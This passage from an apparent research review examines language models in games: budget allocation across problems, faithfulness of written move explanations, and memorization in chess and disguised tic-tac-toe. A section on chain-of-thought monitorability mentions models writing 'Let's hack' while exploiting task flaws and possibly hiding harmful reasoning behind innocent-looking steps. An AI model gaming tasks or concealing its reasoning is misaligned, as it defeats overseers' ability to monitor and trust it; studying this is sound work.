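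To isolate the effect of delay, researchers could run one model on one server and add pauses of different lengths before its orders reach the game. STAR makes a similar comparison between real-time and turn-based play, but its real-time models also differ in skill and in the servers that run them. The experiment should be practical with OpenRA-RL, an open-source Red Alert platform that Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed to tolerate variable response times. If unspent cash rises steadily with the added delay, slow output is at least part of the cause. Slow output can't explain cash that stays unspent even when the game waits for the model.

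## Contests with one shared budget: how models divide their thinking

Even when a game has no time limit on moves, every token of reasoning costs money and takes computing time. A model with a fixed number of tokens for a whole task has to decide where to use them. Resource rationality means using computation where its expected benefit is greatest. A resource-rational chess player recaptures a piece quickly when no other move makes sense, and saves time for positions where a mistake would lose the game.

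*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models spend their thinking this way. Each contest is a set of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with no opponent, so it isn't a strategic game. The study is still useful for research on games because it compares what a model achieved with what it could have achieved by dividing its budget differently.

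### Six problems and one budget

Each domain has 50 contests, each with three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order. The difficulty labels reflect how much three reference models wrote when they solved each problem without a limit. The competing models don't see the labels, and they get one point per correct answer.

The researchers first measured how many tokens or actions each model used on a contest without a limit, then gave it a budget of 20% of that amount (strong pressure) or 80% (moderate pressure). In contests without tools, the budget limits output tokens. In contests with tools, it limits actions, such as running a program, and written reasoning doesn't count toward it. The contests without tools are therefore the better test of how a model divides its thinking.

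This method leaves some models with very few tokens to divide. Wang and colleagues switched off thinking for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 because their developers don't show the thinking text, and this made both models' token budgets small. At 20%, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 15,500 tokens for six abstract reasoning problems, while GPT-5.5 had 36, which also had to cover its answers.

### The equal split and the best split

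To find out what a better division could achieve, the researchers ran every problem on its own, five times at each of five budget levels. The equal-split baseline uses these solo runs to estimate the score if each problem got one sixth of the contest budget. The best-allocation reference, which Wang and colleagues call an oracle, is the split with the most expected correct answers:

maximise Σ qᵢ(bᵢ), subject to Σ bᵢ ≤ B

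Here B is the total budget, bᵢ is the amount spent on problem *i*, and qᵢ(bᵢ) is the share of solo runs at that spending level that solved it. Each of the six problems can get one of the five levels or nothing, so a program can check all 6⁶ = 46,656 splits.

The gap ratio is the share of the reference score that the model failed to achieve:

gap ratio = (reference − actual) / reference

Suppose a contest has three problems and a budget of six units, and the solo runs give these chances of success:

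| Problem | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An equal split spends two units on each problem and yields 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.5 expected solutions. The best split spends one unit on A and four on B, which yields 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, and the last unit can't add anything. A model that spends two units on A and four on C has none left for B and yields 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, so its gap ratio is (1.7 − 1.2) / 1.7, or 29%.

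### Actual scores and the reference

The main results cover 72 combinations of six models, three domains, two budgets, and contests with or without tools. The reference score was higher than the actual score in 71 of them. The two scores tied for Claude Opus 4.8 in maths with a budget of one tool action.

The next table shows scores out of six without tools, averaged over the three domains. The gap ratios are calculated from these averages.

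| Model | Actual, 20% budget | Reference, 20% budget | Gap ratio (%) | Actual, 80% budget | Reference, 80% budget | Gap ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.57 | 3.57 | 28 | 3.86 | 5.00 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.99 | 3.69 | 46 | 3.30 | 4.78 | 31 |
| Hy-3 | 1.72 | 2.92 | 41 | 3.28 | 4.24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.07 | 3.10 | 33 | 3.13 | 4.20 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.58 | 1.50 | 61 | 2.23 | 2.89 | 23 |
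| GLM-5.2 | 1.38 | 2.82 | 51 | 2.05 | 3.33 | 39 |

With the 80% budget and no tools, an equal split also beat three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, but four according to its results section (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8). The equal-split baseline is generous because it counts a problem as solved if any of the 25 solo runs solved it using no more than a sixth of the contest budget. If each run had a 10% chance of doing so, the problem would count as solved 93% of the time.

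The longer prompt doesn't seem to explain the gap. When two of the models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, their accuracy was on average just 1.1 percentage points lower than when they saw that problem alone.

The order of the problems may explain part of it. Without tools, every model did worse on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets, although the order was random. At the 20% budget, each model used between 20.5% and 52.9% of its output on the first problem, compared with an even share of 16.7%.

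### How much of the gap is a real loss?

The reference draws on 25 earlier attempts at each problem, information that no player has. A model in a contest has to guess from the wording which problems it can solve and how much of the budget each will take.

The reference also benefits from luck in the solo runs. Suppose the budget covers only one of two problems, and the model has a 50% chance of solving either. After five solo runs of each, one will often look easier by chance. The reference assigns the budget to that problem and uses its observed success rate, which averages 62%, although no player can expect more than 50%. Even a perfect player would tend to show a gap, which makes 71 out of 72 less striking. Researchers could remove this bias by choosing the split from some solo runs and scoring it on others.

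Some of the published figures also don't fit the described method. The lowest solo level is 5% of a model's natural use, so a 20% budget can cover at most four problems, but three of the reference scores without tools at 20% are above 4, the highest being 4.30. Accuracy on the 50 hard problems is almost always an exact multiple of 2%, as one run per contest would produce, although the paper describes five runs. The exact gap ratios may therefore be unreliable.

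An experiment that doesn't rely on hindsight gives better evidence that models waste some of their budget. Wang and colleagues gave three models tools and a 20% budget, and made them try every problem once before using a second action on any of them. In programming, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 2.60 to 4.10, GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92 and Hy-3's from 1.00 to 1.56. In maths and abstract reasoning, the same rule lowered four of the six scores. The researchers suggest that a first attempt is more informative in programming because compiling and testing a program shows whether more work is likely to help.

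### Why models missed problems they could solve

Ten annotators read the contest records and chose one main cause for each problem that the reference would have allocated budget to but the model missed. In the contests with tools, the causes changed with the budget. At the 20% budget, the most common cause for four of the six models was spending the budget on other problems, which accounted for between 42% (GLM-5.2) and 95% (Hy-3) of their misses. At the 80% budget, the most common cause for four models was stopping after partial progress, which accounted for 38% to 67% of their misses. Qwen3.7-Max mostly started too late at both budgets. Only one annotator labelled each record, so the study couldn't measure how often annotators agreed.

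One programming contest shows the first kind of failure. DeepSeek-Chat, another model in the study, had ten actions for six problems and spent all ten on Problem C. It wrote and rewrote the program, repaired errors, got it to compile on the ninth action and tested it on the tenth. The program was wrong, and the model scored zero. In solo runs, it had solved four of the other problems using two actions each. Problem C was one of the easy ones, so the model hadn't picked a problem that was obviously too hard.

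To avoid this, a model needs some idea of how much more it will need to spend. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have this in four tasks, including Sokoban with a limit of 2,500 tokens. They recorded each model's attempts, replayed them turn by turn, and asked the same model how many more tokens it would need. The model could answer with a range or say the task was impossible.

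In Sokoban, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most puzzles (56.2%), but on successful attempts its estimated range contained the true figure only 46.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 39.1% and gave a correct range 8.8% of the time, but it was the best at recognising attempts that would fail.

In all four tasks, all five models underestimated what they would need more often than they overestimated it. On failed attempts, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, their late warnings were useful. Stopping each attempt when the model first predicted that success was impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts, depending on the model, but would have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

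### Does longer reasoning go where it helps?

Models write more on harder problems. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models logic puzzles in which two of several on-off variables determine an outcome. The models mostly tested one pair after another when there were few variables. As the number of variables grew, they increasingly used each observation to rule out many pairs at once, and their reasoning grew longer. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality can emerge even when training doesn't reward models for saving computation.

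The change of method is some evidence for this, but the extra length is weak evidence. A larger puzzle takes more text to solve even if the solver is wasteful, and these models had no budget and no other puzzle to save tokens for. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the length may instead reflect limits on how well a model tracks intermediate results.

The length of a model's reasoning also depends on how a game is presented. When Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe, for example as a story, models used more tokens per move but played about equally well. The best move was no harder to find once a model had recognised the game, but the models may have needed the extra tokens to work out the disguised position. Capping tokens at the number used for undisguised tic-tac-toe would show whether play got worse without them.

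### Controllers that decide when to think

Another approach is to train a separate program to decide how long a model should think. In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to choose between a short and a long reasoning allowance before each action. For each training example, the agent runs twice from the same state, once with each allowance, and both runs then follow the same policy until the task ends. The controller learns to predict how the two runs differ in final result and total processing. Long reasoning can reduce total processing if it prevents mistakes that the agent would later have to repair.

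When the agent is working on a new task, the controller calculates a score:

U = Q + λG − p₁O − p₂H

Q is the predicted gain in quality from thinking longer, G is the predicted saving in processing, and λ is the weight on G. O and H measure how much the long allowance would strain the remaining budget, and p₁ and p₂ are learned penalty weights for that strain. The agent gets the long allowance if U is at least zero.

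PORA solved 93 of 126 programming problems. The same agent solved 92 when it always had the long allowance, using about twice as many tokens as PORA, and 86 when it always had the short one. When Yan and colleagues shuffled the training results between states, the controller's score fell to 83, which suggests that it had learned something about when long reasoning helps.

PORA's largest reported advantage is less informative, because most of it comes from parts of the agent other than the varying allowance. PORA beat the best rival methods by 17 to 33 percentage points on three memory tests, but the same agent with a fixed short allowance beat them by about 15 to 30 points. On one of these tests, always using the long allowance scored 83.9%, compared with 81.3% for PORA.

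In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to skip reasoning on turns where its earlier reasoning still sufficed. On four benchmarks, the agent used 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens and succeeded about as often. They tested no strategy games, and PORA was not tested on games of any kind.

The closest game result comes from Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, had Llama 3.3 70B write a new plan at fixed intervals. It did best at intermediate intervals, and worse when it planned before every action or never. Telling models to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, so the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide for itself. The trained model scored slightly higher than the untrained 70B model (0.387 compared with 0.379) and wrote 85% fewer tokens.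 But it had also practised Crafter, so its score wasn't due only to better timing of its plans.

Crafter pauses while a model plans. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) reports that in games that keep running, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to choose between thinking and acting handled time pressure better than the alternatives.

### What a game version would need

In four-in-a-row, GPT-OSS-120B won more often at high reasoning effort, but Chen and colleagues didn't test which moves benefited from the extra thinking. A matched baseline like the one in R³-Bench could help test this.

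The simplest version would keep the problems separate. A model could play each of six Chinese chess endgames alone, many times at several token budgets, and then play all six with one shared budget. The equal split, the reference and the gap ratio would then work as they do in R³-Bench. The model would have to be able to win each endgame some of the time, so the endgames would need to be chosen carefully, since the models tested so far rarely won.

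Dividing a budget among the moves of a single game is harder to study. A different move on turn 5 leads to a different position on turn 6, so researchers can't measure each turn separately and add up the results. They would need to restore the same position, with the same opponent and remaining budget, and play the game out after short and long reasoning, as PORA does. They would need about 1,600 games at each reasoning length for the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 55%. A solved game such as Connect Four would take less computation, because software could check whether longer reasoning avoids a losing move without finishing the game.

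Researchers also shouldn't assume that the hardest decisions are the ones most worth thinking about. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) compares how long strong players thought in fast online chess games with the gap between an engine's scores for the best and second-best moves. They thought longest when the gap was around a tenth of a pawn, where choosing the second-best move would barely weaken their position. Players can't know the gap in advance, so this isn't necessarily a mistake. But a benchmark that rewarded models for thinking longest in such positions might reward them for wasting their budget.

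## GAMEBoT and chess puzzles: testing the written reasons for a move

A model that spends more tokens on a move writes more about it, but the text may still leave out the real reason for the move. An explanation can be good in three separate ways:

- It is accurate if its statements about the game are true.
- It is consistent if it supports the move that the model played.
- It is faithful if it reflects what produced the move.

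Suppose Black's king is on g8 behind its own pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and no other black piece can defend the back row. A model playing White moves its rook from e1 to e8 and writes that this is checkmate because the pawns block the king's escape. The explanation is accurate and consistent. But if the model gives check whenever it can, as some models may have done in the Chinese chess endgames, it would have played the same move without noticing the mate, so the explanation isn't faithful.

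The explanation alone can't reveal this, but a small change to the position might. If the pawn stands on h6 instead of h7, the rook move still gives check, but the king can escape to h7. A model that played the move because it was mate no longer has that reason to play it, while a model that checks by habit will probably play it again.

### GAMEBoT's sub-questions

*GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests accuracy by asking models about facts that a program can compute. The benchmark has eight games: Othello, checkers, tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Texas hold'em poker, a negotiation game, and the Atari games Pong and Surround. On each turn, the model answers two or three sub-questions in a fixed format and then chooses its move.

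In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to hit a ball back and forth. The model receives the coordinates of the ball and paddles in recent frames and must work out which way the ball is moving and how high it will be when it reaches the model's paddle. In the prompt's example, the ball has just moved from (75, 144) to (79, 152). The model's paddle is at x = 140 and covers heights 59 to 75.

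1. Both coordinates are increasing, so the ball is moving up and to the right.
2. The ball rises two units for each unit it moves right, and the paddle is 61 units away. Without a wall, the ball would reach a height of 152 + 2 × 61 = 274.
3. The upper wall is at 176, so the ball bounces and comes down by the 98 units it would have risen above the wall. It arrives at 176 − 98 = 78.
4. This is just above the paddle, so the model should move the paddle up.

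The sub-question score averages the model's results on a game's questions and runs from 0 to 1. Some questions are scored by accuracy and others by F1, which penalises both missed and false answers. The game score runs from −1 to 1. In most games, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

### Right answers and good results

Lin and colleagues tested 17 models from 2023 and 2024, and every pair played 20 matches of each game. The table shows the nine models with the highest overall sub-question scores.

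| Model | Sub-questions, all games | Game score, all games | Sub-questions, Pong | Game score, Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
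| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.96 | −0.03 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

Across all 17 models, the two overall scores correlate at 0.92. Lin and colleagues conclude that the sub-questions help explain why models win or lose. That may be right, but a more capable model would probably do better on both scores even if it ignored its own answers when choosing a move. Comparing the same model's moves after right and wrong answers would be more informative.

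In Pong, the two scores are almost unrelated among these nine models, with a correlation of 0.11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest sub-question score but a mediocre record. Lin and colleagues found from its logs that it always tried to centre the paddle on the ball, although the prompt included advice to hit the ball near the paddle's edge. Because the game skips frames, exact centring was sometimes impossible, and the paddle moved back and forth around the right spot and missed the ball.

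Llama 3.1 70B had a different problem in poker, where it sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, a much stronger hand, then bet aggressively and lost all its chips. Inaccurate text can still be faithful to the reasons for a move. Here the model's statement about its hand was false, but the bet was consistent with it, and the mistake may well have caused the bet.

All the models failed some of the harder questions. When they had to list the checkers moves that would lose a piece for nothing, the best F1 score was 0.03. GPT-4o scored 0.01 but had the best checkers record of any model, so these answers can't explain its wins.

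### Following someone else's steps

GAMEBoT's prompts are short tutorials. The tic-tac-toe prompt tells the model to check every row through each empty square, take a winning move if there is one, and otherwise block the opponent's. It also states that the model's intermediate answers count towards its assessment. The resulting text is good evidence of how well a model follows this procedure, but not of how it would choose a move on its own.

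The tutorial in the prompt seems to change how models play. Lin and colleagues had five models play with the tutorial against copies of themselves that were told only to think step by step. The models with the tutorial won 54 tic-tac-toe games, drew 22 and lost 24. In Connect Four they won 58 and lost 42, a difference that luck could explain.

In one tic-tac-toe position, Llama 3.1 70B, playing O, could win immediately in the bottom-right corner, and X could win there on its next turn. With the generic prompt, the model played in the top-right corner and wrongly wrote that this gave X no immediate chance to win. With the tutorial, it checked the bottom-right corner and won. The written check may have led to the better move, but the tutorial also contains strategy advice, which could help a model even if the written steps had no effect.

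Prescribed reasoning steps suit some models poorly. In a later Connect Four test, DeepSeek-R1 drew 8–8 with OpenAI's o1-preview but scored 0.18 on the sub-questions, compared with 0.85 for o1-preview. Lin and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 wavered at length and often failed to state its answers in the required form, so its low score partly reflects how well it follows a format. The researchers loosened the prompts for reasoning models because strict steps can hinder them, but looser prompts also make the answers harder to grade.

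### Training can separate text from play

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compares two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model on chess before reinforcement learning. One version learned to name the best move at once, and the other learned to write out the best line of four to six plies. Both ended up playing about equally well, but the version trained on single moves was much less consistent in its reasoning. It often gave a good answer that had little to do with the reasoning before it.

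Dionisopoulos and colleagues call the other version's reasoning faithful. They had GPT-OSS-120B judge whether the reasoning matched the answer, which tests consistency as the term is used here. A model could pass this test by deciding on a move at once and then writing a matching line to justify it. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) tests consistency without a judge. The model estimates a win rate for each candidate move in its text, and software checks whether it then picks the candidate with the highest estimate.

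Training can also make a model's statements more accurate without helping it find the best move. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a chess model that at first falsely announced checkmate in 28 of 100 test positions. Its justifications used nearly the same wording on unrelated boards. After reinforcement learning, the model stopped making false announcements and made more legal moves, but it did not find the best move more often. The reward gave the lowest possible score to any false claim of checkmate, so the training discouraged these claims directly, although Kshirsagar describes their disappearance as a side effect of rewarding legal moves.

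### Hiding the move

A consistent explanation should help a reader work out which move it supports. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed judging explanations by how well they help an observer predict a model's output, while controlling for explanations that give the output away. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) ran a similar test on 200 endgame puzzles from the chess website Lichess.

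GPT-4.1-mini chose a move in each puzzle and explained it in three styles: briefly, as a calculation, and as a teacher would. Parfenova then masked the explanation by deleting the text that gave the move away. Another model, the decoder, received the board and the masked explanation and had to name the move. Parfenova calls the share of moves the decoder names correctly "move recoverability".

In the earlier example, masking would leave something like "this is checkmate because the king's own pawns block its escape". A decoder with enough chess skill could find the rook move from that. Strict masking removes written moves and direct references to them. Maximal masking also removes all square names, phrases that place a piece on a square, and any mention of promoting a pawn.

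Parfenova tested two decoders on 50 of the puzzles. The table shows how often each one named GPT-4.1-mini's move.

| What the decoder received | Llama 3.3 70B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Explanation only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Board and strictly masked explanation | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Board and maximally masked explanation | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Board and explanation from another puzzle | 0.7 | 1.3 |
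| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0 | 73.7 |

With three explanations per puzzle and strict masking, Llama gave about four more correct answers than with the board alone, and Qwen gave two more. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance. The high rates in the last row come mostly from explanations that name the move.

The moves the decoders recovered were also usually wrong, since GPT-4.1-mini solved only 7% to 10% of the 200 puzzles. In one puzzle, a decoder recovered GPT-4.1-mini's move from the masked text, e5 to e6, but the solution was d5 to e4.

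Chess vocabulary made explanations easier to decode but was a poor guide to whether the move was right. In pawn endings, players often talk about promotion or "opposition", in which the two kings face each other and neither player wants to move first. When an explanation used a term that suited a pawn ending, GPT-4.1-mini as decoder recovered the move 55% of the time, compared with 26% otherwise. The move was correct 14% of the time with such a term and 11% without. In rook endings, explanations with suitable terms were also easier to decode, but the moves were correct less often, at 9% compared with 14%.

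### Why the recovery rates may mislead

The decoders were weak chess players. Given only the board, neither matched the move more than 5% of the time, the rate expected from guessing at random among 20 legal moves. A decoder that can't find a checkmate gains little from reading that the move is checkmate. A stronger decoder might gain much more from the same masked text.

Both decoders also often named no move, which Parfenova counts as a failure. With strict masking, Llama named a move only 44% of the time. If we count only those cases, its success rate is 16.9%, compared with 9.2% from the board alone. The masked explanations may therefore convey a little more than the table suggests, but still far less than the unmasked ones.

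GPT-4.1-mini did much better as a decoder of its own explanations, recovering 38% to 39% of its moves on all 200 puzzles under strict masking. We can't tell how much the masked text contributed to this result, because a model that sees the same board again may simply choose the same move. Parfenova ran the board-only comparison for the other two decoders but not for GPT-4.1-mini.

Illegal moves also cause difficulty, because a decoder that considers only legal moves can't recover them, however good the explanation is. Only 42% to 59% of GPT-4.1-mini's moves were legal, depending on the style of explanation.

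Masking can also delete the reason along with the move. In a pawn ending, the reason for a move may be that the king must reach e6 before the other king does, and masking the square removes most of that explanation. But strict masking leaves some clues. When Parfenova audited 60 strictly masked explanations, 57% still contained words about promotion, which narrows down the move considerably.

The test gives good evidence that unmasked explanations are easy to decode because they name the move. It gives weaker evidence that the rest of the text contains little information about the move, and no evidence about frontier models. A model that solves most of these puzzles might write explanations from which a good decoder could find the move even with the move masked.

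### Explanations from the wrong puzzle

Parfenova also tested whether explanations change how a model ranks moves. Qwen2.5-32B ranked every legal move in the 50 puzzles by its probability of writing that move. Given only the board, it ranked the correct move in its top three in 42% of puzzles in the brief-style runs and 40% in the calculation-style runs. Adding an explanation from a different puzzle lowered these figures to 26% and 22%. With teaching-style explanations, the drop was smaller, from 36% to 30%.

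So irrelevant text can make a model less likely to choose the correct move. If the explanations borrowed from other puzzles still named moves from those puzzles, some of the effect may come from the model copying those moves, similar to the repetition of failed moves in Gumaan's experiments.

The explanation written for the same puzzle, even unmasked, didn't reliably raise the correct move's rank. With that explanation, the scorer ranked GPT-4.1-mini's own move first in 40% to 60% of puzzles, compared with 8% to 10% with only the board. The higher rate is probably close to the maximum, because the scorer ranked only legal moves and about half of GPT-4.1-mini's moves were illegal.

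These results show that an explanation can influence a model that reads it. But Qwen2.5-32B didn't write the explanations, so its rankings aren't evidence of what produced GPT-4.1-mini's moves.

### Should anyone read the reasoning?

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give a model's written reasoning. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that calling this text "thinking" is misleading and gives people false confidence in the answers. They doubt that a reader can learn from the text how the model reached its answer, though they don't dispute that writing it helps models.

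Their most striking evidence comes from small models trained to find paths through mazes. The training examples included a record of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by the correct path. In some versions, the researchers swapped the records so that each maze came with the steps for a different one. Models trained only on swapped records did about as well on new mazes as models trained on correct records, and sometimes better. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed swapped and correct records. This suggests that the models benefited from a consistent pattern in the text, whether or not the steps matched the maze.

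Kambhampati and colleagues also report an experiment with people who couldn't check a model's answers. When the participants saw the reasoning or a summary of it, they trusted the answers more, including the wrong ones. The researchers therefore recommend checking the answer itself, which is easy in a game such as chess, where an engine can grade the move.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, are more optimistic about written reasoning as a safety tool. Almost all frontier models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each token. A long series of steps, each depending on the last, doesn't fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Some of the real reasoning must therefore appear in the text when a task is hard enough. Models often write down their reasoning on easier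 tasks too, even though they don't need to. For example, models have written "Let's hack" when exploiting a flaw in a task.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning is incomplete and that the model might hide harmful reasoning behind harmless-looking steps. They recommend monitoring the written reasoning alongside other safety measures and warn that innocent text is not strong evidence of safety.

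The two positions are largely compatible. A developer can treat a written plan to cheat as a reason to investigate without treating a sensible explanation as a reason to trust the answer. The positions conflict more over training. Kambhampati and colleagues would let developers optimise the text purely for correct answers, even if it stopped looking like language. Korbak and colleagues want developers to consider what they would lose if nobody could read the text.

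Monitoring also doesn't require complete faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a reader can follow the text (legibility) and whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer (coverage). *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training can make reasoning more useful to a monitor. It also notes that text can't help a monitor if it adds no information beyond the prompt, and that recent frontier models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

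### What the games add

The chess explanations support Kambhampati and colleagues' warning about trust. GPT-4.1-mini usually chose the wrong move but explained its choices in suitable chess terms, and a reader who doesn't play chess might well have believed the explanations. Kshirsagar's model wrote fluent, recycled sentences announcing checkmates that didn't exist.

But these results bear only indirectly on the dispute, because most of the text in GAMEBoT and all of GPT-4.1-mini's explanations came from models without special training in reasoning. Korbak and colleagues consider such text less trustworthy, because models are under pressure to make it look helpful, as they are with any other answer. Kambhampati and colleagues set aside explanations written after the fact as a separate matter.

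The experiments on reasoning models are more relevant, and they partly support both sides. In four-in-a-row, deleting the analysis of the chosen move often changed the move, as Korbak and colleagues would expect. But the deeper lines of play seemed to matter very little, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the model's internal activity contained ideas that it never wrote down. Someone monitoring either game could have learned something from the text, but it was not a full account of the model's reasoning.

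Korbak and colleagues' argument is strongest for decisions that a model can make only by writing out its reasoning, but neither experiment was limited to such decisions. Researchers could isolate them by selecting chess puzzles that a model solves with written reasoning but fails without it. They could then cut each trace off before the model names its move and have a strong decoder predict the move, with and without the partial trace. If the trace made the predictions much more accurate, that would show that the text is useful to a monitor. Replacing the trace with one from another puzzle, as in the maze experiments, would test whether the model needs the text's content or only needs to write something.

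## Chess, card games and ARC-AGI-3: memory, test setup and opponents as sources of error

A model that plays well may have worked out its moves or remembered them. Its score also depends on the test setup and the opponents it faced. Several experiments vary one of these factors while holding the others fixed, and some of the effects are larger than the usual differences between models.

Memory is hard to rule out directly, because companies rarely disclose what their models trained on. Software that detects whether a model trained on test questions doesn't solve the problem. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) covers ten detection methods that worked initially, but further training on clean questions hid the evidence. Game researchers therefore tend to change the game and check whether the model still plays well.

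### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave models three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions are openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. To make positions that only resemble real play, the researchers played 20 random plies from the start of a game and kept the final position if it wasn't in the database. For the random positions, they placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board.

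Each model saw one position at a time and returned one move. The table shows how often two models returned an illegal move with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

| Model | Familiar (%) | Resembling real play (%) | Random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. A player who knows how a knight moves should be able to move it legally on any board.

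However, random positions probably also make it easier to break the rules. For example, the side to move may be in check, which makes most moves illegal. In one random position that the paper discusses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 both suggested moves that left White in check. Pleiss and colleagues propose a follow-up with rare positions that match familiar ones in material and number of legal moves, which would help separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty.

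Pleiss and colleagues also measured the quality of the moves in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A chess engine calculated how much each move worsened the position, with losses capped at 1,000. An illegal move also counted as a loss of 1,000. Moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss from about 51 centipawns to 12 in familiar positions, and from about 850 to 299 in random ones. The percentage improvement was smaller in the random positions, although GPT-5 used five times as many tokens there. They conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memory.

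This conclusion seems too strong, because reasoning helped most where memory was least useful. It reduced the loss by around 550 centipawns per move in the random positions and by only 40 in the familiar ones.

Claude's 72.0% illegal-move rate on the 500 random positions is partly a result of the token limit. The researchers capped its answers at 1,024 tokens, and it reached the cap in 200 positions because it wrote out its reasoning first, against the instructions. A truncated answer with no legal move counted as an illegal move. Without the truncated answers, the rate was 54.3%, though the positions where Claude wrote the most may also have been the hardest.

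### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

Random chess positions are new, but the game is still recognisable. Rada and Lisý instead used PlyBench, their software for testing models on games, to change how tic-tac-toe looks while keeping all its positions.

In one disguised version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a grid with the rows 2-7-6, 9-5-1 and 4-3-8, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. A player who holds 2 and 7 therefore threatens to complete a line by taking 6. Because this grid is a well-known puzzle, Rada and Lisý also made a less familiar version by adding 5 to every number. Another version presents the numbers as jumps across a river.

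The table shows the share of moves that were optimal against a perfect opponent, and the share of reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Original, optimal (%) | Plus 5, optimal (%) | Plus 5, named (%) | River, optimal (%) | River, named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 82.7 | 100 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 43.5 | 99.1 | 71.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 27.7 | 95.9 | 76.4 |
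| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 | 25.6 | 70.3 | 18.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 98.6 | 63.3 | 72.1 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 78.5 | 42.4 | 84.4 | 48.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite provides the best evidence against pure recall. When the numbers were 5 higher, it named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its summaries but still played almost perfectly. On the river version, it named the game even less often and played much worse. Recognising tic-tac-toe may have helped it in the other versions, or it may have lost track of the river story.

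A model can also recognise the game without naming it and then use strategies it remembers. Rada and Lisý acknowledge both problems. A useful test would keep the model and the disguise the same, and compare the moves from traces that name the game with the moves from traces that don't.

### New names, hidden cards and new rules

Disguising a game can make it harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names in the logical descriptions of their 35 games and had models work out the position after five moves. With the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro got the whole position right 73.4% of the time. This fell to 64.3% with random strings, 58.3% with labels such as "term1", and 52.3% with unrelated words such as "chair". GPT-OSS 120B dropped from 38.9% with the original names to between 1.4% and 8.3% with the replacements.

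Replacing the original names with unrelated words caused the largest drops for all four models, probably because the words' ordinary meanings were distracting. If the drops came only from losing remembered games, all three kinds of replacement should have caused similar drops, because they all remove the original names. The drop from the original names therefore overstates how much the models relied on memory.

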